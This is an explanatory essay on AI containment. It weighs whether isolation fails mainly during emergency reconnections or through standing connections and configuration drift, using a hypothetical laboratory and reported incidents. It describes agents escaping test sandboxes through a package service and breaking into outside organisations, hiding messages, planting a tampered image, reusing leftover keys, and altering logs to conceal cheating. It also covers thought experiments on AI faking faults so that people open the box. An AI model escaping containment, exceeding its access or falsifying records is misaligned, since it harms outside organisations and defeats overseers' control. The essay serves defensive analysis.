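# Emergency reconnections as the weak point of AI containment

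## Isolation, and the occasions on which it is opened

In computer security, isolation is any arrangement meant to stop a system from reaching outside systems or being reached by them. Governments, banks and power companies isolate their most sensitive computers. AI developers do the same with models under test, and people proposed confining AI long before any AI needed confining. But nobody can update, repair or get much work out of a system that nothing can reach, so sooner or later someone opens a connection.

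Some people argue that an AI system's isolation fails mainly when staff open it temporarily to fix something, deal with an incident or rush out a product. Others instead blame plain mistakes and the ordinary connections that stay open all day. A third group argues that isolation cannot contain a system that is both capable and useful, whatever the staff do. Supporters of all three views can often cite the same breach as evidence, so the terms need careful definitions.

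### One agent and four barriers

A laboratory may want to test whether a new AI agent can repair a broken program. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands and to read and write files, and it works through many steps without a person prompting each one. The laboratory wants the test to be realistic, but it doesn't want the agent's commands to reach the company network or the internet.

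The strictest choice is an air gap between the protected system and outside networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sets two conditions: the two sides have no physical connection, and data crosses only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. For the laboratory, this would mean putting the agent, the model behind it and the machines that run the model in a closed room, then having a person carry the broken program in and the repaired one out. Vendors use the term more loosely. *What is an air gap?*, an IBM explainer by Flinders and Smalley, also counts "logical" air gaps, where software partitions separate systems that remain interconnected. These partitions provide isolation but don't meet Shirey's definition.

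People who test agents more often use a sandbox, a restricted computing environment separated from its surroundings mostly by software. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a definition under which the sandbox keeps software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". The isolation therefore depends largely on which resources somebody decides to authorize.

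The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published its own sandboxing tools. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* grades a sandbox on which tools it lets the model use, how well it protects the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. In this design, the model stays outside the sandbox. A control program, also outside, sends in the model's commands, and only those commands run inside. Even a tightly closed sandbox therefore needs one working channel to the control program for the test to run.

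Another option is a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. NCSC (2026), guidance for operators of industrial systems written by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies in six other countries, notes the advantage that the hardware fixes the direction, so a wrong setting cannot restore two-way traffic. A diode pointed inward would let the laboratory send data to the agent without giving the agent a way out, but the repaired program could not get out either. Adding a second diode in the opposite direction would more or less restore the two-way link, and NCSC advises against pairing diodes this way with software on the trusted side managing the traffic.

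Modern programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of software that developers download from public registries. A package proxy is a compromise between cutting an agent off from these registries and letting it contact them directly. It is an internal server that fetches packages and keeps copies for the agent to install. OpenAI describes such a set-up in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which agents under test got out of their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had a computer with a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while a separate layer controlled what that computer could reach. Some workloads were supposed to run with no internet or tools. Others could browse through a controlled web cache, or install packages through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service. OpenAI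 used the internal service because the agents needed packages, and because it reduced direct contact with the outside and made the work more reliable.

### What an isolated system still needs

One problem with isolation is that software goes out of date. Flinders and Smalley note that staff have to update air-gapped computers by hand, that the computers become vulnerable if nobody does, and that the portable drives used for transfers can carry malware. The laboratory therefore has to either leave old flaws in its test machines or risk letting in malware when it fixes them.

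The agent also needs data, and testers are not good at predicting which data it will need. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that pointed to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. AISI says it is hard to predict what tools a model will need during a long task. A tester who has to guess will either allow more access than the test requires or discover halfway through that the agent has too little.

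Repairs also often require someone outside. NCSC gives remote vendor support as an example of outside access to industrial equipment, and advises routing it through an intermediary machine so that the vendor never connects to the equipment directly. Test results also have to leave the isolated system. Sometimes the agent cannot work at all without a link. When testing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, AISI first blocked all external network access except for internal proxies to the language models.

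Constant needs are usually met with a standing connection, a permitted link that stays open during normal operation. Examples include the laboratory's package proxy and AISI's proxies to the language models. Occasional needs are handled differently.

### Maintenance, incidents and urgent deployment

A temporary reconnection is a connection that someone opens for a limited time, for maintenance, incident response or deployment, and intends to close afterwards.

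Maintenance is the most routine of these occasions. For example, an engineer might open a route to a supplier's server for an evening to patch the laboratory's test machines. NCSC recommends this practice, which it calls just-in-time access, because connecting only when there is a need gives attackers less time to get in. But the same guidance mentions that operators may switch off some monitoring rules during maintenance to avoid false alarms, so the link can be open while fewer alarms are working. NCSC wants the security team to know about each maintenance window, so that the alerts are turned back on afterwards, and someone to check that the maintenance is genuine, because attackers can disguise their activity as maintenance.

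Incident response both closes and opens links, usually in that order. NCSC asks operators to keep a tested isolation plan, which might include, for example, cutting off a vendor whose own systems have been compromised and re-enabling its access once the danger has passed. Responders may also need new links, for instance to fetch a fix or to let outside investigators see the logs. The last stage is restoration, when operators return a system to service after a fault or a security incident, and it tends to happen while people are waiting to use the system.

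Suppose, as a case of urgent deployment, that the agent's repair turns out to close a security hole that criminals are already using against the laboratory's customers. The laboratory planned to review the code for a week, but now somebody wants it on the live servers tonight, and the quickest way to get it there is a direct link out of the sandbox.

Any of these openings can be planned or unplanned. An emergency reconnection is a temporary reconnection that is unplanned and made under time pressure. US federal security controls make a similar distinction for user accounts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces the text, in which organisations create temporary accounts through their normal procedures when there is no rush, and emergency accounts in a crisis, when activation may bypass the usual authorisation. Opening a link for an hour of patching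 scheduled a month ahead is therefore a temporary reconnection but not an emergency one. If an engineer opens a link at three in the morning to restore a failed service, that is an emergency reconnection, and probably nobody has reviewed it.

Break-glass access is a prepared override that lets someone skip normal access checks in an emergency. It changes a person's permissions rather than connecting a system, but an engineer can use it to open a firewall and make an emergency reconnection. NCSC reserves break-glass access for safety incidents and wants every attempt to use it to trigger the security team's most serious alarm. Organisations usually log its use and review it later, so it is one of the few kinds of emergency access that anyone could count.

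### Sorting the cases

Two labels, occasion and route, are enough to classify a breach. The occasion is what was happening when something crossed the boundary. It can be normal operation, a temporary reconnection, or unknown if nobody has published the reason. The route is how it crossed, and a breach can have more than one route.

| Route | Meaning | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Standing connection | A permitted link that stays open in normal running | The agent misuses the package proxy |
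| Unnoticed opening | A connection that exists by mistake while those responsible believe the system is isolated | Nobody switched on the firewall rule, and the sandbox can reach the internet |
| Deliberate opening | A link that someone knowingly opens outside the normal arrangement | An engineer connects the sandbox to a supplier for a repair |
| Barrier flaw | A defect in the isolating hardware or software that lets something cross although the settings are as intended | A bug in the sandbox lets a command run on the host machine |

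In some cases it is easy to identify when and how isolation failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment run by another firm, Irregular, and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened during normal operation, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, neither firm knew of the mistake until Anthropic began reviewing its records in the week of 23 July.

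The UK institute's incident that summer looks similar but belongs in a different category. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test in which the testers had given them open internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this decision from the misconfiguration that gave access in the other incident. AISI's case is still a standing connection in normal running, not a deliberate opening in the table's sense, because the access was part of the test's ordinary conditions. One could fairly object that agents with open internet access were never isolated, so no isolation failed, which makes the incident weak evidence for any theory about isolation.

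OpenAI (2026) states that its test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the package service. The escape therefore involved two routes, a standing connection and a barrier flaw. The occasion is harder to classify because the package service had just come back from an outage. It went down late on 4 July under heavy use by agents. OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, took it offline on 5 July, added protections that day and the next, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet through a separate flaw in Artifactory.

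The occasion for this breach is classed as normal running, with a note that the link had been restored one day earlier. Nobody had opened the link just for the repair, planning to close it afterward. The package service had resumed its usual job and would have kept doing it. The breach is therefore weaker evidence that reconnections are the weak spot than its timing suggests. Haste in those few days may have left the second flaw unfound, but the classification doesn't show whether it did.

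A few other cases need a rule. If an engineer opens a link for a repair and forgets to close it, the route is both a deliberate opening and an unnoticed one. The occasion is the temporary reconnection, because the link would not exist without the repair. This rule favors the view that reconnections matter most. Disks that staff carry across an air gap are harder to classify. Disks brought in every week are treated like a standing connection, and a disk brought in for one repair is treated like a temporary reconnection. The date that counts is the date of the crossing, even if the damage or the discovery comes months later.

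### What "mainly" could mean

The claim that isolation fails mainly during reconnections can be read in at least three ways. On the share reading, most failures happen during temporary reconnections. On the rate reading, an hour of reconnection is more likely to include a failure than an hour of normal running. On the harm reading, failures during reconnections do more damage than other failures.

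The rate reading can be true even when the share reading is false. Suppose the laboratory opens its supplier link for one hour a month and leaves the package proxy on all the time. The supplier hour might be by far the most dangerous hour of the month, but the proxy might still account for most of the breaches because it is open so much longer.

A high share of breaches during temporary reconnections is not, on its own, a reason to think that reconnecting is a bad idea. If the laboratory followed NCSC's advice to its limit and opened every link just in time, it would have no standing connections, and almost any breach through a permitted link would happen during a temporary reconnection. The share would be close to 100% even if each opening were well guarded and breaches had become rare.

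An hour of reconnection could be more likely to go wrong than an ordinary hour and still do less damage when it did. People tend to be watching during a planned opening, and they can cut the connection. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, nobody was watching for an escape through the opening because nobody knew it was there. But a reconnection could also do more damage, because alarms may be off during maintenance and a visitor's link can reach further than anyone intended. NCSC describes a contractor who connects to service one piece of equipment and, because the network has no internal barriers, can reach every other device on it.

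Testing each reading also requires different evidence. A list of breaches with the occasion of each would test the share reading. Testing the rate reading also requires records of the uneventful hours, including harmless reconnections that nobody had cause to write up. Testing the harm reading requires a common measure of damage and has to allow for the likelihood that large breaches are investigated more fully than small ones. The choice of reading affects the laboratory's priorities. If most failures happen during reconnections, the reconnection procedure is the first thing to fix. If reconnections are merely riskier per hour, it makes sense to keep them short and few, and to spend most of the effort on the package proxy.

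## The view that temporary reconnections are the weak point

Parts of this view appear in several places, but nobody seems to have published an argument for all of it as applied to AI. The plainest statement is about ordinary secure networks. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine and AI identities, writes that many security teams encounter air-gap failures only after someone has abused "a maintenance workflow, a contractor device, or a trusted update path". NHIMG gives no figures, and a trusted update path may well be a standing connection, in which case that example supports a rival view.

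The closest argument about AI is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In the post's model, researchers open channels to a boxed AGI to study it, and the AGI can use the same channels to manipulate them into helping it escape. The post concludes that adding channels is "one of the strongest ways to weaken failsafes". But the channels are for research, not repairs, and the argument applies equally to a channel that stays open for years.

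*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models AI containment on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. It comes close to the view that temporary reconnections are the weak point in a couple of places, but it starts from the risk of ordinary use. Turchin argues that every use of a powerful AI carries some chance of disaster, so it should be used as little as possible. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per use, the chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 uses is about 90%. On this account, the total risk grows each time the system runs, whether or not anyone has opened a connection.

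Anyone who wants to defend the claim therefore has to assemble the argument for it. The best version is probably that a single fault can weaken several protections on the same night. Saying that repairs involve many separate risks is a weaker argument, because that is true of most work.

### One repair, from fault to closure

On a Friday evening, the storage system behind the laboratory's test machines fails and stops the agent's test halfway. The results are due on Monday. The on-call engineer phones the supplier, whose technician wants to inspect the fault remotely and then install new firmware (the software built into the device), but the laboratory's firewall blocks both.

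The engineer could refuse to reconnect the system, but strict isolation makes refusing harder. The assurance company DNV points out in *Air-gapped systems* that patches reach such systems slowly and that responders have to work from inside them. Even outside monitoring requires sending data out, which weakens the isolation. So when something serious breaks, people may be most tempted to reconnect the systems that are well isolated.

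The engineer opens a route to the supplier. An alarm for unknown traffic keeps going off, so the engineer silences it, then turns off a malware scanner that is slowing down the update. NCSC's guidance accepts that operators may switch off some monitoring rules during maintenance. The security vendor Trend Micro, in *Down and Exposed*, tells customers to keep protection running throughout, even on machines with no internet connection. Trend Micro has an interest in saying this because it sells a product for the purpose, but the advice suggests that some customers do turn protection off.

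The remote session doesn't fix the fault, so at eleven the technician arrives with a laptop and a USB drive. Nobody at the laboratory has met them before. Trend Micro warns that devices people bring inside can infect closed systems, some of which cannot run anti-malware software, and NHIMG lists service laptops and preloaded firmware among the routes into such systems. Portable drives have certainly caused such infections. Turchin cites Stuxnet, malware that entered Iranian infrastructure on one.

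At midnight the engineer checks only the firmware's version number before installing it, though on a weekday two people would check its digital signature and try it on a spare machine. There is little evidence that people check less carefully in an emergency, although most readers will find it easy to believe. The obvious example is OpenAI's July rebuild of its package service. OpenAI restored the service before the leaders in charge of the response understood that agents were using it to leave one another messages, and agents reached the internet through it again within two days. It isn't clear that hurry caused this incomplete understanding, and an unhurried review could also have missed a flaw that nobody knew about.

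The firewall change needed a second approval, but the second approver was asleep, so the duty manager used the break-glass account instead. NHIMG notes that some organisations keep fixed passwords or keys for emergencies, which can leave a legitimate account with more power than it should have. Turchin would forbid the duty manager's decision because no single person should have the authority to let an AI out. That rule is sensible, but it is hardest to follow when only one person is awake. It also matters who may declare the repair finished. OpenAI's plans after the July incident include clarifying who approves restoration, which suggests that this was unclear before.

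By two in the morning the storage works, so the engineer deletes the firewall route and goes home. But the supplier's account still exists, the alarm is still silent, and the technician's remote-support program is still running on one machine. On Monday the laboratory tells its managers, in good faith, that the test environment has no outside connections.

Fairfields' *We Don't Connect to the Internet* describes a partly similar case from a real site. A contractor visited a network that was supposedly kept off the internet for security reasons. The engineers there had arranged for a 4G router in the control panel because they needed remote access and vendor support, and they had told neither IT nor management. This single anecdote shows that the need for repairs can lead to a hidden connection, but Fairfields doesn't say that anyone meant the router to be temporary, so it doesn't show that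 a repair link stayed in place after the repair.

Suppose the storage fails again in March and May. The first shortcut caused no visible harm, so the engineer leaves the supplier's account active to save time, and by the summer nobody thinks of it as an exception. This is also only an argument, and it complicates the view it supports. If agents misuse the account in August, they do so during normal running, through a link that staff now treat as permanent. The repairs created the weakness, but anyone classifying breaches by when they happened could reasonably count this one under everyday connections.

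### Four controls and one bad hour

OpenAI concluded from July that each security objective needs several independent controls, so that agents have to beat all of them at once. The engineer's repair removed much of that difficulty, because it led to the open route, the silent alarm and the skipped approval at the same time.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a laboratory has four controls, each misses one attempt in ten, and an agent tries the boundary once an hour. If the controls fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. During a repair that disables three of the controls, one attempt in ten gets through. If there is one such repair hour in a 730-hour month, it accounts for about 58% of the month's expected escapes. If the repair disables only two controls, that share drops to about 12%, even though an attempt during the repair is still 100 times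 as likely to succeed as one at any other time.

The result therefore depends on how many controls one repair disables, and nobody has published that number for AI laboratories. It also depends on the controls being independent the rest of the time, which they often aren't. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, so a single weakness there was useful to many agents even when no repair was under way. The more weaknesses ordinary controls share, the greater the risk during normal operation, and the smaller the share of the total risk that comes from repairs.

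### The same repair, booked a month ahead

Much of the Friday-night story depends on the timing. If the laboratory had scheduled the firmware update for a Tuesday the following month, some of the steps would have gone differently.

| Step | Planned opening | Emergency opening |
|---|---|---|
| Staff suspend checks | Still likely, because maintenance sets off alarms on any day, but staff can list what they turn off | Likely, and probably nobody keeps a list |
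| Unfamiliar people and equipment enter | Still likely, but staff can confirm who is coming and scan the laptop first | Whoever is free comes, with whatever they carry |
| Staff cut verification short | Unlikely unless the job overruns | Likely |
| Someone overrides the approval rules | Rarely necessary, because the usual approvers are available | Likely |
| Staff leave part of the link open | Still possible, although a closing time is in the calendar | Likely, because people go home once the system works |

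Suspended checks, outside equipment and half-closed links can be problems in any temporary reconnection. Only the shortened verification and the override occur mainly in emergencies, and the evidence that haste itself causes breaches is weak. The claim that temporary reconnections are the weak point is therefore currently better supported than the narrower claim about emergencies.

Planning a reconnection can add a danger. A supplier, a contractor or an agent with access to the maintenance calendar knows when the link will open and can wait for it, whereas nobody outside can schedule an attack around an unexpected fault. Suspending safeguards can also do harm even when it is planned. Turchin notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened while operators were simulating an accident. And a planned job can turn into an emergency if an update fails shortly before the maintenance window closes.

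### An agent on the inside

The arguments so far would also apply to a bank or a power station, but an AI agent under test is already inside when the link opens. An outside attacker has to find a one-hour opening within that hour. OpenAI found that the longer it let its models work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox. But a persistent agent also keeps trying during the other 729 hours of the month, so persistence alone doesn't make reconnections a weaker point than standing connections.

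OpenAI reports that models learned during training to probe and exploit their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An outage could therefore give the agent a reason to look for another way to finish its task just when the engineer has a reason to open the boundary. It is still hypothetical that such probing would coincide with a repair, and the laboratory can easily prevent this by pausing the agent before anyone changes the firewall.

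Pausing the agent doesn't remove what it has already left behind. In July, agents placed an altered software image in OpenAI's package service under a trusted name. If the test systems had created or restarted a certain kind of machine, that machine could have fetched the image and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. But restarting machines is a large part of most repairs, and if a repair crew had restarted one of this kind while an outside connection was open, the planted image could have run with that connection available.

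The evidence that later agents can use leftover material is firmer. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the same service, and used them to regain administrator access. As far as OpenAI's account shows, this happened without any reopening. Agents have also planted material that a restart could have triggered, but no published incident shows leftover material that was harmless until someone opened a temporary link.

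A repair may leave part of the problem in the model itself. OpenAI notes that the agents which found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July had trained while the old message board was running. It thinks reinforcement of such behaviour in training probably made the idea more obvious to them. The engineers had replaced the service, but the agents returned to it with the same training. Trend Micro recommends that responders deal with the cause of an infection and make sure the machine's environment is clean and stays clean, but for an AI agent this may not be enough.

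### A reason to cause the fault

An agent that benefits from repairs might break things so that they need repair. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an early version of this idea, in which a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes may create work for itself to earn more. Similarly, an agent rewarded for fixing broken systems may have a reason to break them, even if it has no wish to escape. This would threaten isolation only if the fault led people to open a connection.

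The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong took that further step in a comment that Turchin quotes. Turchin had proposed stopping an AI with a secret code that gives it the greatest reward it can have, so that it would not resist. Armstrong objected that the AI would then care only about getting the code, and might misbehave so badly that "humans are forced to open the box". An explainer on boxing, *Why can’t we just “put the AI in a box”*, describes a simpler version of this thought experiment, in which the AI fakes a malfunction and tries to manipulate the engineers who come to look at its code.

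Formal work on shutdown supports this logic, within limits. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies an agent whose designers have corrected its goals so that the stop button itself gives it no reason to act. The correction does not remove any separate incentive in those goals to press the button. In simulations where the agent's goal is to make cars, and pressing or disabling the button reduces production, that loss discourages it from doing either. The same should hold for repairs. An agent has a reason to cause an outage only if it values what it gains from the repair, such as a new connection, more than the working time it loses.

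The laboratory wants its agent to report a failing disk, but a strict rule against agents causing their own repairs would punish that honest report as well as sabotage. The philosopher Elliott Thornley includes a similar rule in his definition of the shutdown problem, under which the agent must try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

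An AI has already caused such an occasion, though apparently not on purpose. OpenAI does not report that the heavy use that led to its July outage and rebuild was deliberate. A laboratory still has to repair an accidental outage as urgently as a deliberate one.

### Responders who need the AI

Turchin's argument closest to the reconnection view concerns the investigation after a fault. Even a stopped superintelligent AI may be dangerous, because the AI may have designed an escape route that relies on people examining its failure, for example by reading its logs.

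No published case goes that far, but agents have tried to falsify records. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the observed attempts to alter tool-use records changed the logs that graders and monitors finally saw, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that investigators had to separate the real effects of the July attack from decoy activity. A misleading log can waste an investigator's time, but getting the investigator to open a connection is much harder.

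Investigators may also have another AI read the records. Hugging Face used language-model agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to give an AI whatever access it asks for. In the invented laboratory, the engineer might even give the agent under test administrator rights to fix the storage system, since it is good at repairs and nobody else is awake.

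Hugging Face's response was more careful than that, partly by accident. The responders first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the attack commands they needed to analyse. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face counts it as a benefit that no attacker data or credentials left its systems, so in this case the need for AI led to a more closed arrangement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but this didn't give the AI any more access to Hugging Face's systems. The argument that defenders will grant an AI sweeping access in the middle of an emergency still has no published case to support it. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet a capable model before any incident and to make sure they can run it in-house,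 so that a provider's safety filters can't block the work and the attack data and credentials stay inside.

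## The view that everyday connections and errors matter more

People who hold the main rival view think most supposedly isolated systems have working connections on any ordinary day, some permitted and some forgotten, so an attacker or an AI agent doesn't need to wait for an emergency. They doubt that the laboratory was isolated even before the Friday-night repair, and if it wasn't, the repair didn't endanger its isolation.

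The argument is older than AI agents and comes mostly from people who secure industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, factories and waterworks. In 2011 the engineer Eric Byres called protection by air gaps the number one security myth in that field. Byres reasoned that a control system needs a steady supply of outside data, such as software patches, corrected control programs and help from vendors. If a company unplugs the network cable, its staff bring the same data in on laptops and portable drives, which are harder to manage.

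This list doesn't clearly favour the everyday view. Patches, corrections and vendor support are all maintenance, so someone who blames temporary reconnections could cite most of the same examples. The two views differ over whether the connection stays in place between maintenance jobs, and the argument from need doesn't settle that.

A reply published that July, *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), argues more moderately that real air gaps survive in the most sensitive control systems, and that elsewhere one-way gateways can provide most of the benefit while still letting data out. Its author had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells such gateways.

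The figures supporting the view that everyday connections matter more come from a May 2011 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, testified that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found an operations network separate from the company's business network. It found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

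McGurk later went further, in remarks that appear in FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk*. McGurk said that in each of more than 500 assessments, somebody had given an assurance that the networks were not connected, and it was wrong every time. Some of the links looked harmless, such as a printer that both networks shared to save time and money.

These figures are counts of connections, not breaches. The links ran to the office network, so an intruder from the internet would usually have to get into the office first. The average in the later remarks is again about 11, which suggests that the two sets of assessments overlap and the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

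### The worm at Davis-Besse

A breach in 2003 shows how an everyday connection can matter. On 25 January, a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disabled two monitoring systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The firewall of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, blocked the port that Slammer used, but the worm went around it. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that the worm travelled from a contractor's network along a dedicated line into FirstEnergy's corporate network, and from there into the plant's.

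According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the line served a consultant who provided software for a server. The line joined the corporate network behind the firewall, so the firewall's rules didn't apply to it. The worm's traffic then overloaded the plant's network. Operators lost a display of safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for just over six hours, but the plant's control and protection functions kept working. The harm was small, partly because the reactor had been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over its vessel, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*.

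In February 2002 the commission sent FirstEnergy and other plant operators an order warning about outside connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but never told the plant's computer engineers, who, according to Poulsen, were responsible for the line. Markey (2003), a member of Congress who wrote to the commission about the case, understood that this was why the line had stayed in place. If so, it remained open for about eleven months after the warning. The engineers also didn't know about a patch that Microsoft had released six months before the worm arrived.

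Davis-Besse is good evidence for the everyday view. There is no sign that anyone opened a link that day for a repair or an emergency. The consultant's line was a standing connection, and anyone who thought all outside traffic passed through the firewall had overlooked it. But FirstEnergy had deliberately joined the plant's network to its corporate one, so this was a failure of a firewall, not an air gap. The commission's notice also doesn't give the line's installation date or indicate whether anyone meant it to be temporary. The plant was in a long repair shutdown when the worm struck, so the line could conceivably have been part of that work, although the notice links it only to the consultant's software.

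During the clean-up, FirstEnergy took the infected server off the network, patched it and reconnected it, apparently without trouble. We know about this reconnection only because the worm had drawn a regulator's attention to the plant.

### How a permitted service becomes a way out

The engineers could have removed the consultant's line once they knew about it, but a service that the protected system needs is harder to deal with. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The safest rule would forbid the program to call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. The workable rule is that the customer must either trust or confine every program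 that the confined program calls.

In the laboratory, the agent is the confined program and the package proxy is one of the programs it calls. The proxy needs to reach the public registries, so the laboratory can't confine it as tightly as the agent and has to trust it. The agent has no internet connection of its own, but it can send requests to the proxy, which has one. If a flaw or a permissive setting lets the agent make the proxy do more than fetch packages, the agent gains the proxy's access, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

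The model interface raises the same problem. A long test might involve thousands of exchanges with the control program, which runs outside the sandbox and has wider access than the sandbox does. Each exchange gives that program text that the agent has influenced. The laboratory has to trust the program to treat the text as data and never as instructions.

Logs also leave the sandbox, because people want to read them elsewhere. Lampson describes a program that writes a file for its owner to collect later, and a log works in much the same way if an outside program opens it. He also describes a program that hides information in the amounts on the bill for running it, since its owner has to receive a copy. A standard bill format reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but doesn't eliminate it. The laboratory's closest equivalent to the bill is probably the list of packages the agent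 requests, since the proxy passes some of those requests to the outside world.

Not all of these links have to stay open. The laboratory could copy a fixed set of packages into the sandbox before a test and then disconnect the proxy, though the agent would get stuck if a package it needed was missing. The laboratory could also send logs out through a data diode. NCSC suggests diodes for bringing logs into an isolated monitoring network, but cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so the contents still need checking. The model interface, however, has to stay open for as long as the agent works, so someone who holds this view can argue that almost any useful test needs at least one standing connection.

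### How small changes add up

The settings around these services also move gradually away from what the designers intended, which is called configuration drift. In March the laboratory adds a firewall rule for a new package source. In May a second team asks to use the proxy, and in July somebody widens a range of permitted addresses because a test keeps failing. Each change is reasonable, and each reviewer, if there is one, looks only at the latest change.

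*Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) provides some evidence that everyday errors matter. Wool checked the rules of 84 corporate firewalls, collected between 2003 and 2005, for 36 kinds of error. On 42% of the firewalls, the rules let in traffic for Microsoft services that worms were known to exploit. More than 80% let over 256 addresses send email directly out of the network, which in a large company means the company isn't properly controlling its outgoing mail. Firewalls with more complex rules had more errors, and those running newer software versions had no fewer errors than those running older ones.

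For one of the two firewall brands in the study, Wool measured complexity as the number of rules times the number of network interfaces, plus the number of objects (the machines and groups that the rules refer to). Suppose the laboratory starts the year with 20 rules, three interfaces and 50 objects, which gives a score of 110. By December it has 35 rules, a fourth interface for the second team, and 70 objects, which raises the score to 210, although no single change looked important. The median score for that brand in Wool's sample was 1,117, so the laboratory's firewall would still be simple by corporate standards.

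Wool's study is a snapshot, so it doesn't show whether any firewall got worse over time. A longer list of rules also has more places for a mistake. Wool acknowledges that the sample may lean towards badly configured firewalls, because it came from organisations that wanted an audit and were willing to buy software for it. The errors are departures from good practice, not breaches. The study makes drift a plausible cause of openings, but we can't infer from it how often something gets through them, especially in an AI sandbox twenty years later.

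### Systems that everyone calls isolated

Drift would do less harm if people looked for it, but staff decide where to look partly based on what they believe about a system. If the laboratory's inventory lists the sandbox as isolated, the security team has little reason to watch for traffic leaving it, and patching its machines will seem less urgent. Anthropic and Irregular were in roughly this position before they discovered that their test environment could reach the internet.

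In 2017, for example, a senior Homeland Security official assured Congress that American voting machines "are not connected to the internet". Monahan, McFadden and Martinez (2020) report in *Experts find nearly three dozen U.S. voting systems connected to internet* that ten independent specialists tested such assurances by searching the internet for election systems, and found more than 35. Officials do not seem to have run a similar search. But the "not connected" label can't fully explain why systems stayed online, because one of the specialists, Kevin Skoglund, showed the reporters three that were still online after officials had heard about the problem.

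Some of the disagreement was about what counts as being connected to the internet. Engadget (2019) quotes a vice-president of the manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), as saying that nothing connected to the firewall was exposed to the internet. David Jefferson, a computer security specialist, replied that a system connected to a firewall is connected to the internet, even if its address isn't visible. ES&S had also denied for some time that its systems contained remote-access tools, before admitting to a senator that some did.

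An AI laboratory can easily have the same misunderstanding. A sandbox with a package proxy is accurately described as having "no direct internet access", but a manager could reasonably take that to mean it has no way to reach the internet. The NCSC recommends scanning from outside to find exposed equipment, but this might not reveal the manager's mistake, because an agent can have a way out that isn't visible from outside. To check for one, someone has to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

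### Where standing links come from

Those who blame temporary reconnections can reasonably reply that many standing connections may have started as temporary ones. If so, those who blame everyday connections are treating the results of temporary reconnections that were never undone as a separate problem.

The election systems fit this reply well. *Swing State Voting Systems Were Left Connected to the Internet for Months* (Morris, 2019) reports that the wireless links were supposed to be active only briefly, for testing or sending preliminary totals after the polls closed, but researchers found that some had stayed open for months or even years. ES&S disputed this and said there was no evidence that any of its voting systems had ever been compromised, and the original report didn't describe any break-in. The case therefore shows temporary links becoming long-term ones, but not a breach through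 them. It also doesn't support the narrower claim about emergencies, since election dates are known in advance.

Other links have different origins. The printer was shared to save money. Developers choose a package proxy and a model interface when they design a test, and expect both to stay connected. So the reply can't apply to every standing connection, and nobody seems to have counted how many it does apply to.

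The result could change completely depending on whether forgotten links count as everyday connections or emergency ones, because they stay open for so long. Suppose the laboratory opens its supplier link for an hour every month and closes it on time, or 12 hours a year. If staff forget to close it once after a repair, it stays open for 8,760 hours over the following year, 730 times as long. Anyone who counts those hours as normal running will probably conclude that everyday connections are the problem, while anyone who attributes them to the repair will conclude that emergency reconnections are.

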